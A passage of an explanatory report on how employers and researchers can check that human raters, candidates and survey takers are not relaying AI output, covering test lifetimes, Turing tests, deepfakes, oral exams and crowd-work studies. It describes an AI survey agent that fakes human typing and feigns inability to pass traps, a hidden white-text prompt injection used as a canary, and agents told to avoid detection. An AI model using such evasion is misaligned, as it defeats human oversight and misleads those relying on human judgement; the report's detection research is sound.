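| Best horizon at the start | About 15 minutes | About 1.5 hours |
| Doubling time | 185 days | 135 days |
| Lifetime from the formula | About 24 months | Under 2 months |
| Actual lifetime | About 15 months | Up to 6 months |
| Best horizon at the end | About 1.5 hours | About 5 hours |

Version 1 lasted less time than the formula predicted, and version 2 lasted longer. Measurement error could explain part of the miss on version 2. METR (2026), a note on the limits of time horizons, puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, which shifts the forecast by one doubling time. That is enough to cover version 2's six months, but not version 1's early end.

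The versions also failed by different standards, version 1 when a model beat almost all applicants and version 2 only when a model matched the best of them. The time limit doesn't measure how long the task takes, because nobody ever finishes optimising the program.

Hume built version 2 around what Opus 4 did badly, which probably mattered too. CAPTCHA designers have similarly kept the puzzles that current models fail. In METR's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A test-setter who picks from the tasks that the model always fails therefore gets a much stronger test than its length would suggest, though the advantage may last only until the next model.

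The 50% threshold also hides how gradually a test weakens. METR's curve has the form

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(L/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task of length $L$. According to tdo, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, which makes $\beta$ about 0.8. A model with that curve would already complete about 24% of tasks four times as long as its horizon. If 95% of people passed such a test, the likelihood ratio would be about 4 on its first day and 1.9 at the end of the eight months. Getting the model's pass rate down to 5% would take a task almost 40 times as long as the horizon.

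A test that nearly everyone passes keeps a little value after the expiry date given by the formula. If AI success rates follow a curve like GPT-5's, going from 50% to 80% success on the test takes about two and a half doublings of the task length AI can handle, or ten months if each doubling takes four.

### The cost in people's time

With a horizon of one 40-hour work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a day-long software task stopped being a good test about eight months before the horizon reached a week. A task that takes a person four work weeks would remain a good test for about seven months. To remain one for a year, a task would have to take a person about ten work weeks.

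A contractor who had to provide a day-long proof every week would spend a fifth of their working time on it. The take-home test avoided this problem because each applicant took it once, for the chance of a well-paid job, though even then its four-hour length proved awkward. Von Ahn and colleagues insisted on short tests for similar reasons when they proposed CAPTCHAs.

Making tasks moderately longer doesn't help much either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Checks in this range are about the longest that an employer could demand regularly, and stretching one from 2 minutes to 30 would take 15 times as much of people's time while making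 it barely harder for the models.

An employer also can't create a long task by stringing short puzzles together. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a model can tackle each separately. Version 3 of the take-home is a set of mostly independent puzzles, so its resistance to AI comes more from their strangeness than from its two-hour length.

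### Unfamiliar puzzles and realistic work

Switching to a different kind of task can keep a test hard for models longer than lengthening the task can. In its note on limits, METR reports that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models saw the screen poorly. If both horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a visual task would stay beyond models' reach 19 to 24 months longer than a software task of the same length. Models have since become much better at using computers, so that gap may have narrowed.

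Hume chose unfamiliar problems for version 3 because a model can draw on far more past examples than any person. The drawback is that a puzzle unlike the job is weaker evidence of who would do the job well, though Hume concludes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." With version 1, Anthropic could check whether high scorers became good engineers. For version 3, Hume reports that scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work and that one of the most capable engineers on the team outscored every candidate. These early results are encouraging, but Hume gives no figures.

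It is unclear whether version 3 still works against the models released since. Unfamiliarity alone has become a weaker defence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of the third ARC-AGI test, where the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Version 3's puzzles are different from those games, and Hume has not published them for others to try. But the test depends on the puzzles staying unfamiliar, so candidates who share the questions could make it useless sooner.

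Realistic work can still be hard for models when nobody can grade it automatically. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is closer to an overseer's work than speeding up a program is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

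Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, the horizons those forecasts imply are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times longer than those Google measured on its own. By the lifetime formula, a 33-fold gap corresponds to about 18 months. The comparison is rough because the companies' internal tasks and grading differ from METR's, but it suggests that a messy, realistic task could remain hard for AI longer than a tidy one of the same length.

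Such tasks are hard to use as a test. Hume says the engineers' current work is tough debugging, system design, checking that systems are correct and simplifying Claude's code, and that these are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. An expert has to judge each answer, which takes more work than counting clock cycles, and the expert could hand the judging to a model too. The human lead in judgement is also shrinking. Faisal says that every model was "clearly below the bar" on METR's evaluation-design task a year earlier, and that Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

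## Live conversation, video calls and oral examinations

Nobody watched the candidates who took Anthropic's take-home test, so they had time to consult a model or a friend. A live check is meant to prevent this. The person has to answer at once, the examiner can ask follow-up questions that nobody could have prepared for, and on a video call or in person the examiner can see who is answering.

People can cheat on a live check in two ways. They can have software hold the whole conversation, generating the words and, on a call, the voice and face as well. Or they can join the conversation themselves and repeat a model's answers, which a check for synthetic faces would not detect.

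### Text conversations

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran controlled versions with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific. Each judge talked to the person and the machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. A typical game had eight messages. Some models received only a brief instruction to pass as human, and others also received a persona to play. The researchers then ran a 15-minute version with 205 more people, where a typical conversation had 22 messages.

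The likelihood ratio in the table is the share of games in which judges picked the person, divided by the share in which they picked the machine. ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s, included to check that judges were not just guessing.

| Machine | Time limit | Judges picked the machine as human | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% | 0.4 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% | 0.8 |
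| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 1.8 |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 0.7 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% | 0.8 |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 4.9 |

A ratio below 1 means seeming human was, if anything, evidence of being a model. GPT-4.5 could beat real people because judges compared both witnesses with their own idea of how people and chatbots write, and the model came closer to their idea of how a person writes. GPT-5's 59% is only marginally above chance, but GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and there is little reason to expect newer models to do worse.

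Tripling the time made no difference to LLaMa's result. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which criticises the five-minute limit, cites ten games with no time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 nine times. Ten games can't show that the extra time helped, because GPT-4 was an old model by then, and Jones and Bergen's judges identified GPT-4o, without a persona, 79% of the time in five-minute games.

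Better judges might help more than longer conversations. The judges in this study had no training and mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The undergraduates, who shared a campus with the people they were judging, did somewhat better than the Prolific group, though GPT-4.5 still fooled them 69% of the time. Judges who decided a witness was human because the witness didn't know something were often right. Employers would find this sign hard to use, because interviewers normally reward people for knowing the answer.

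*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 also passed a smaller test in Finnish, with 36 participants.

Software can identify the human in the same conversations more accurately than the original judges did. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts to automated judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, picked the human conversation in 89% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, compared with 55% for the original human judges. Longer conversations were not reliably easier to judge. An employer usually has only one conversation to judge, with no human one for comparison, and GPTZero's accuracy on single conversations was 77%. The automated judges were also newer than the models they judged, which may have given them an advantage.

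### Fake voices and faces

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio or video that imitates a real person. In February 2024, CNN reported that an employee of a global company had transferred $25 million to scammers after a video conference. According to *Shaking the Fake* (2024), the scammers used a real-time deepfake to impersonate the company's chief financial officer.

In one of the larger cases since then, New York prosecutors announced charges in November 2026 against three men whose group allegedly used AI to mimic chief executives and took about $129 million (Brinsa, 2026, *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*). The case has not come to trial. One targeted employee received a nondisclosure agreement and the name of a lawyer to call, which gave the employee a reason not to check with anyone else.

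Face-swap tools put someone else's face on a real person, so a human can be present on a call under a false identity. In oversight work, a relay could use one to sit in for the contractor the company hired. If the participant were fully synthetic, no human would be on the call. A forecaster writing in Fortune (2025) expected software to generate entire video-call participants in real time during 2026.

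Most measurements of how well people spot fakes use recordings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments of voice clips from 1,768 people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a Turing test with spoken dialogues, which is closer to a conversation with a fully synthetic caller. For video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) measured people's judgments of real and fake clips. In *Is this real?*, 1,901 undergraduates each rated 70 ten-second clips. The University of Florida (2026) reports how detection software did by comparison.

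| Material | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Voice clips | Right on 71% of fakes and 64% of real clips | 94.5% for the researchers' own detector |
| Spoken dialogues | Right on 84% of machine dialogues and 70% of human ones | 45% on average for nine AI models acting as judges |
| Video clips | Right on 72% of fakes and 79% of real clips | Not measured |
| Ten-second video clips | About two-thirds right overall | About chance |
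| Still pictures of faces | About chance | Up to 97% |

For the spoken dialogues, the likelihood ratio is about 4.3, since people judged 70% of the human dialogues and 16% of the machine ones to be human. People seem to tell humans from machines better by voice than by text, at least with the voice systems in that test. The ratio is only 2.2 for the voice clips in Müller and Choong's game, but the game showed people the most convincing fakes more often, which lowered their scores.

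The decline since 2021 in the voice study also came mostly from listeners rejecting real voices. They caught almost as many fakes as listeners in a similar study five years earlier, but accepted only 64% of real recordings, down from 73%. An interviewer who has become suspicious of everyone will turn away more honest people without catching more fakes. Confidence doesn't help either, because people judging video clips were as sure about the fakes as about the real ones.

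None of this shows how well software would detect a fake on a live call. A detector that is excellent on the kinds of fake in its training data can be poor on others. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. For live calls between two people, *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that software that tracks where the other person is looking was 82.5% accurate against two real-time methods. The researchers warn that the software could wrongly flag people with a squint or with social differences that affect their gaze.

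### Asking for an unexpected movement

The examiner can ask the caller to perform a short physical action, chosen at random from those that a fake does badly. Software or a person then inspects the result for visible or audible errors. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed this for phone calls, and *PITCH* (2024) tested 20 audio tasks. A recording made in advance can't respond to a random request, and although real-time software can, the unusual action may distort or delay its output.

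*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested face-swap detection in 108 live video sessions with six volunteers. Two-thirds of the sessions used a face swap. When people sat still, a detector separated real from fake sessions with an AUC of 0.878. When they performed a series of random actions, the same detector reached 0.988. Actions also took longer in fake sessions, typically by a second, but response time alone gave an AUC of only 0.732.

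The complete system accepted 88.9% of the genuine sessions and 2.8% of the fakes, a likelihood ratio of about 32. That is stronger evidence than nearly every puzzle websites used between 2023 and 2026 could provide. But the 2.8% comes from two missed fakes out of 72, so the true miss rate could be close to 10% and the ratio around 9. The researchers also excluded sessions that timed out.

The system rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions, so where fakes are rare, most of the callers it rejects would be honest. If 1% of 10,000 callers used a face swap, the system would catch about 97 of those 100 and reject about 1,100 honest people. All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group. Someone who can't make the requested movement would need another way to pass.

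The choice of action also matters. Some kinds of action did not clearly improve detection, and one made fakes from one of the two tools harder to detect than when the person sat still. Firc and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the actions whenever the tools change. As with CAPTCHAs, the useful actions are the ones that current software does badly.

Some checks of this type depend on fakes being slow, so they will stop working once fakes can be generated fast enough. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) examines a check based on eye responses. Its AUC is almost perfect when generating the fake adds at least 75 milliseconds of delay, but falls to 0.717 at 25 milliseconds and to 0.502, about chance, with no delay. Running ten rounds instead of one raises the AUC at 25 milliseconds to 0.966 but doesn't help when there is no delay.

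Passing one of these checks shows that the face on the screen belongs to the person in front of the camera, but it doesn't show where that person's answers come from.

### Oral examinations

An examiner can test whether someone understands a piece of work by asking them to explain it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, did this because students in their New York University course were handing in thoughtful project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class.

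The final examination in one course was a spoken conversation with an AI examiner, which 36 students took in one semester and 37 in the next. The examiner asked about the student's own project and then about a case from the course. The conversation lasted 22 minutes on average in the first semester and 30 in the second. Three language models graded each transcript.

Follow-up questions help only if students can't predict them. In the first semester, the instructors told the AI examiner to pick one of eight cases at random. It chose the same case in six of seven examinations during the first week, so a student could easily have told the next one which case to expect. In the second semester, ordinary code picked the case, and no case came up more than 22% of the time.

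*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that questioning people about their work measures something the work itself does not. An AI system questioned 247 students in an operating systems course about programs they had submitted. Almost all the programs passed the automated tests. Students' oral scores had no detectable correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07), but a moderate one with their average grade across the degree (0.42).

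One would expect this if a model had written much of the code, but also if the oral examination rewarded general ability or fluent speech, which help with other courses too. Low scores can also have innocent causes. In the first semester at New York University, students averaged 1.94 out of 4 on experimental design, and the instructors concluded that they had spent too little class time on it. When they spent more, the average rose to 2.70.

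Oral examinations by humans take a lot of time and money. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) mentions a course in which examining 40 students took 20 hours. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would cost $750 for 36 students, or about $21 per student, and that a 30-minute AI examination would cost about $3.40 at the voice service's full rate. A 20-minute typed conversation, the format that *Scalable Conversational Assessment* tests, costs about 25 cents. However, the student doesn't speak in a typed conversation, and the text results above suggest that little then prevents a model from taking the examination.

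Reliability is harder to judge. When the three grading models worked independently, they gave identical scores on 29% of items in the first semester and 49% in the second. After reading one another's reasons, they agreed on 74% and 86%. This later agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement, since one grader's mistake can spread to the others. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first group, and the instructor accepted most of the models' stricter scores, but only after seeing the models' evidence. Human grading isn't a reliable benchmark either. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* cites a case in which 28 graders of an introductory programming course had almost no consistency, even though they shared a set of criteria.

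About two-thirds of the students who answered a survey thought the examination had tested their real understanding. Only 33% in the first semester and 56% in the second considered the examiner fair. The share who found the examination more stressful than a written one was 83% in the first semester and 63% in the second. Some of the stress and perceived unfairness came from faults such as asking several questions at once, which the instructors reduced. But a spoken examination also favours people who talk quickly, and one international student knew the material but struggled to put it into English under pressure.

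Making the examination fairer can make it easier to cheat. At first the AI examiner interrupted after five seconds of silence, while students were still thinking. The instructors raised the limit to 15 seconds and plan to use 30. The longer wait helps slow speakers but also gives other students time to read a model's answer.

### A real person with a model's answers

The AI examiner could sustain a half-hour conversation, so requiring students to answer at speaking pace offers little protection. A model that can ask a follow-up question at that pace can also suggest an answer to one. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had students record themselves on camera, but they accept that neither the video nor the transcript would expose a fluent student who repeated a model's answers naturally, and they know of no complete remedy.

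Employers have run into the same problem. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, describes an engineer who used AI tools to cheat in a remote interview, even though the interview was live and the person on the screen was real. The company that hired the engineer found out and dismissed them after two weeks.

Estimates of how common cheating is in job interviews vary widely. Fabric, which sells an interview platform, found signs of cheating by 38.5% of candidates in nearly 20,000 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026, and by 48% of those for technical jobs, according to the human-resources association SHRM. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, reported by EnterpriseAM, 6% of 3,000 job seekers admitted to some kind of interview fraud. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, because job seekers have reason to deny cheating and Fabric has reason to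 find it. If only 6% of Fabric's candidates cheated and its system caught all of them, it would also have to wrongly flag about 35% of the honest candidates to reach 38.5%.

Many employers have responded by meeting candidates in person. Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025) lists Google, Cisco and McKinsey among those that brought back face-to-face interviews for part of their hiring. A recruitment firm in Dallas estimated that requests for them had risen from 5% to 30% in a year. These figures reflect how worried employers are and don't measure how many cheats the interviews caught.

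An in-person interview also costs more than a call because of travel and the interviewer's time, and it excludes people who can't easily travel. These drawbacks may be minor for a hire who will stay for years, but they are major for a rater whom a company pays by the hour and may never meet.

### What the conversation adds and what the room adds

Meeting in person provides most of the protection against a fully synthetic person, because no current software can physically attend. Some schemes for proving personhood require physical meetings for the same reason. If the examiner also checks the person against an identity document, an in-person meeting stops most relays as well. A typed conversation provides almost no protection against a well-prompted model, and a spoken one provides some for now. Asking for random actions on a video call provides more, but only while real-time fakes remain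 visibly flawed or slow.

Explaining a decision and defending it under questioning gives evidence that someone has read and understood the work, which merely sitting in a room does not. This evidence is as good by telephone as face to face if nobody is feeding the person answers. Making sure of that is difficult and depends on being in the room, where an examiner can see the desk, take away the phone and notice someone reading. Even so, Ipeirotis and Rizakos point out that earpieces and glasses with cameras are already turning up in job interviews.

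Both kinds of evidence of human oversight last only as long as the meeting, so an employer could regularly question raters about decisions they have just made. Half an hour of questions each week would take just over 1% of a rater's 40-hour week, compared with a fifth for a day-long test, although a human examiner would have to spend the same half-hour.

A rater could prepare for an oral examination by asking a model to explain its verdicts. Ipeirotis and Rizakos don't mind this in students, because anyone who can answer arbitrary questions about the material has learned it. It would also be acceptable in someone who approves an agent's commands, since that person's job is to understand what a command does. But it would not be acceptable in someone who supplies preference labels, because the preference would still be the model's even if the rater could defend the choice of reply well.

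## Paid raters and survey takers who use a model

Raters can pass off a chatbot's preferences as their own, and how much this matters depends on how many do it. The best measurements come from crowd workers, who do small online jobs such as labelling data or answering surveys through sites like Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They work in much the same conditions as a contractor who rates model answers at home, with nobody watching and a chatbot available in another browser tab.

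### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

An often-cited 2023 estimate is that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar for each medical abstract they condensed into about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a model. They also had human-written summaries of the same abstracts from an earlier study, done before ChatGPT existed.

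They trained a classifier on those human summaries, the abstracts and 320 ChatGPT summaries. It was right 99% of the time in tests, and 97% when the abstracts were not in its training data. GPTZero had recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

The researchers then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It gave 21 of them (46%) a probability above 50% of being a model's work, and 15 (33%) a probability of at least 98%. The published range of 33% to 46% therefore comes from using two thresholds. The statistical uncertainty is wider, since the 95% interval for the lower figure starts at 20% and the one for the higher figure ends at 61%.

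Keystroke records supported the estimate. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared almost no wording with the abstract, it labeled 10 as model-written.

A month later, a larger study of 168 workers on Prolific produced estimates of 33% to 35% for model use on the same task (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). The task is very well suited to a chatbot, so both studies' estimates are probably too high for work that takes a single click.

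### Requests and obstacles

For their main experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the task. Some workers were asked to use their own words or were directly asked not to use a model. Some saw the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy its text, or worked on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table shows the estimated share of summaries written by a model.

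| | No request | Request to use own words | Direct request not to use a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 27.6% | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| Abstract shown as an image | 21.5% | 19.8% | 15.9% |
| Copying and pasting blocked | 24.1% | 19.3% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut model use by a little over 40%. Asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect. With about 80 workers per version, each figure could be off by five or six points, so small differences between versions mean little.

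Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT was a poor way to detect its use. Strict rules identified 31 people who had finished implausibly fast or pasted traces of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT.

The measures also had drawbacks. Blocking paste removes one of the best signs of model use, so the remaining cheating is harder to detect. Among summaries classified as human, those by workers who had seen the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Suspected model summaries kept more keywords than human ones (40% against 31%). An employer who only wants good summaries might therefore prefer the model's, but they don't help an employer who wants to know what people think.

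In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran newer experiments with a survey about drones and privacy. In the summer of 2025, they paid 250 people to take it, in five groups of about 50. They suspected model use if someone copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. These rules didn't work for the group whose page blocked pasting, so they judged each of that group's responses individually.

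| Group | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|
| Prolific, five-minute survey | 8% |
| Prolific, ten-minute survey | 2% |
| Prolific, asked to agree not to use AI | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five-minute survey | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, pasting blocked | At least 27.5% |

The request may have worked, but a fall from four people in 50 to none could easily be chance. Blocking paste seems to have reduced model use on Mechanical Turk without improving the data. In that group, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation, and 14% left no keystroke data, probably because they had disabled the script that recorded it.

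The choice of platform mattered more than any request or obstacle. But the 84% on Mechanical Turk may not represent 41 separate people, since 41% of that group had closely related internet addresses. Prolific's 8% is not evidence that model use there has fallen since 2023, because people have less reason to use a model for a short opinion survey than for a medical summary.

Only 67% of suspected model users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just been shown, compared with 91% of the other participants, although every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried could answer it. Xu and Malkin suspect that the low scorers used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. Since 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, the gap may be due more to that platform than to model use. But if their explanation is right, it matters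 for preference labels, which raters also give by clicking, because a rater who doesn't want to read two long replies can pick one at random faster than a chatbot can compare them.

Different safeguards also seem to catch different people. Rilla and colleagues describe a Prolific study in which 45% of pilot participants copied or pasted something, which is at most an upper limit on model use. For the main study, they blocked pasting, added two versions of reCAPTCHA and hid white text instructing any model reading the page to mention hazelnuts. Sixteen participants, or 1.6%, mentioned hazelnuts, and only two of them had low reCAPTCHA scores. Several other participants passed every check but submitted identical nonsense.

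Simply asking for human answers, or asking about AI use, may work better on agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their survey to three commercial browser agents, 90 times each. Google's Gemini refused every time. When the survey asked for human answers only, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. When asked about AI use, agents that finished the survey admitted it in 61 of 63 cases. Telling an agent to avoid detection generally made it less likely to finish. These results depend on how the companies trained their models, and someone who builds an agent for cheating can choose another model or write a better prompt.

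### A synthetic respondent and attention checks

Survey researchers have long used attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right, such as an instruction to select "disagree". Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a system to see whether a model could pass them. One part reads and operates the survey page, with simulated mouse movements, reading times and typing errors. The other is a language model, here OpenAI's o4-mini, given an invented age, education, income and home state and a memory of its earlier answers.

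Westwood ran 20 published attention checks 300 times each on an AI system, which failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Even if every human passed, a human would be only 1.002 times as likely as the system to pass, so a pass is almost no evidence of a human. A failure would be stronger evidence. If people failed 5% of the time, they would be about 30 times as likely as this system to fail.

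The system also avoided traps meant to expose models through abilities few people have. It declined 97.7% of tasks such as writing code in an old programming language or reciting the Constitution, claiming it couldn't do them. Told to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if a language model, it typed 17 every time. It was less convincing on state capitals, naming about 75% of them correctly, which is implausibly high for the general public. Dgani and colleagues' questions on cognitive biases did catch this system, so the weakness is in attention checks rather than in all possible questions.

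In a reply to Westwood, Rothschild and colleagues complain that survey researchers lump different cases together. They distinguish a person who gets help with some answers, a person who hands a whole survey to an agent, and an agent that keeps taking surveys on a panel with no human involved. Westwood's experiments test whether an agent can complete a survey, and they argue that this is little evidence of whether one could get past the tracking on a managed panel. They also object that Westwood withheld the system's code, which prevents others from checking the result.

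Gordon works for Prolific, which runs the kind of panel the reply defends, and Rothschild used to advise the company. Both ties are disclosed in the reply. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and its authors then published it themselves.

The distinction is sound, and it limits what Westwood's result can show about opinion polls. It is less reassuring about paid raters, who already have genuine accounts and identities. The reply also says that researchers have well-established ways of detecting and reducing AI help. Its example is a study of prevention by Veselovsky and colleagues, including Gordon and Rothschild, which found that more than half of the model use continued even with the most effective measures.

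### Eight tasks meant to require effort

Experimental economists often use "real-effort tasks" to measure how hard people are willing to work. These tasks are dull enough that doing them takes effort, and simple enough that almost anyone can do them. They seem like a natural way to make raters prove their effort, as long as a model can't do the tasks for them.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested eight common real-effort tasks on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model attempted each task 20 times, working from a screenshot and a neutral instruction. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly.

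| Task | What the participant has to do | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Number pairs | Find the two numbers in a 4 × 4 grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Letter decoding | Turn seven digits into letters using a key | 94.1% |
| Sequences | Give the next number in a pattern | 90.0% |
| Distorted text | Copy 12 warped letters and digits | 77.4% |
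| String entry | Copy nine symbols, such as slashes and brackets, including spaces | 37.0% |
| Counting zeros | Count the zeros in a table of 150 ones and zeros | 27.2% |
| Sudoku | Complete a 6 × 6 grid | 25.0% |

Most of the models failed at counting zeros, a task that takes only patience, although they easily did mental arithmetic that people find demanding. Belotti and colleagues therefore recommend perceptual tasks such as counting zeros to researchers who worry that participants will use models.

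The averages make that advice look better than it is, because a cheat can choose a model that does better than average. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time and copied 75% of the symbol strings, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the sudokus. Choosing the best model for each task gives an overall accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 82.5% for the best single models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To reach 93.1%, each of the other five tasks must have had at least one model with a perfect score.

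This calculation slightly overstates how well a cheat would do. The best of 23 scores will usually include some luck, and 85% is 17 correct answers out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. The cheat must also know which model to choose, although the paper's results would help with that. Even so, counting zeros correctly is weak evidence that a human answered. If people never miscounted, the likelihood ratio would be 3.7 against the average model and only 1.2 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study tested no people, so the real ratios could be lower.

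#### What a cheat would earn

The paper assumes a payment of 25 cents per correct answer and subtracts what the model costs to run. For model $m$, the average net gain on a task with 20 questions is

$$G_m=0.25\times 20\,a_m-C_m$$

where $a_m$ is the model's accuracy and $C_m$ is its cost for the 20 questions in dollars. GPT-5.4 got 16.5 of 20 right on average, which would earn $4.13. Running it cost about 20 cents, so the net gain was $3.92, the highest of any model. The lowest was $2.66, for o3. A perfect and unpaid participant would have gained $5.

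The result depends little on the model's price or the assumed payment. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a much cheaper model, was 78% accurate and cost three cents per task, for a net gain of about $3.87. At five cents per correct answer, GPT-5.4 would still net about 62 cents per task.

The calculation leaves out the cheat's time and the risk of losing an account. The researchers consider the time negligible because software could take the screenshots and enter the answers. The risk depends on detection, and they suggest looking at changes in accuracy rather than at wrong answers. People usually improve with practice or get worse as they tire, and they try harder for money. The models' accuracy didn't change systematically over a session, and promising them 50 cents per correct answer had no effect. A cheat who knows about this test could add errors to the early or late answers, so the test works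 mainly against careless cheats.

#### The token limit

The study probably understates what the models could do on the hardest tasks. Belotti and colleagues limited each response to two minutes and 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the reasoning, and counted any response that exceeded either limit as wrong. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

Adding three numbers fits easily within that cap, but checking 150 cells one at a time, or working through a sudoku and correcting mistakes, may not. The model could therefore have failed some of those tasks because it reached the cap before finishing, and the paper doesn't report how many. The 25% for sudoku and 27.2% for counting zeros are better read as scores under a tight cap than as the limits of the models' ability.

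Someone who cheats can set a larger token budget. At GPT-5.4's price of $15 per million output tokens, a response that uses all 2,048 tokens costs about three cents. The cheat could allow about eight times as many tokens, or about 80 times as many with Flash Lite, before the output alone cost more than the 25 cents a correct answer earns. A completed sudoku is also easy to check, so software could make the model try again until the grid was valid.

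The newest models in the study came out in March 2026. Gemini Pro gained 22 points between versions 2.5 and 3.1, which were released eight months apart, so humans may no longer outperform models on the three hard tasks.

### Scoring raters against each other

A separate task doesn't show who did the actual rating, so evidence of effort in the ratings themselves would be better. With written answers, employers can at least look for a model's style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers had noticed some written by a model, most often because of how they read. This check doesn't work on preference labels, which have no writing style.

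Peer prediction scores people's answers by comparing them with other people's, so the employer doesn't need to know the right answer. It relies on people who read the material carefully tending to notice the same things. But people who ask ChatGPT will agree even more. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to discount agreement that a model alone could produce.

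Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each say which reply is better, A or B, in the same 200 pairs. Alice and Bob read the replies. Carol and Dave both copy the same chatbot, which picks A in 100 pairs and B in the other 100. In the 100 pairs where the chatbot picks A, Alice and Bob each pick A 70 times. They both pick A in 60 of the 100 pairs and both pick B in 20, so they agree in 80. In the 100 pairs where the chatbot picks B, the numbers are the same with A and B swapped.

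Paying for simple agreement would reward the wrong people, since Alice and Bob agree 80% of the time and Carol and Dave 100%.

An older form of peer prediction subtracts the agreement expected by luck, which it estimates by comparing one rater's answer on one pair with the other rater's answer on a different pair. All four people choose A half the time, so any two of them would match by luck 50% of the time. Subtracting that leaves 30 points for Alice and Bob and 50 for Carol and Dave, so the method still favours the copiers. It would catch two people who always chose A, because they would match just as often on different pairs.

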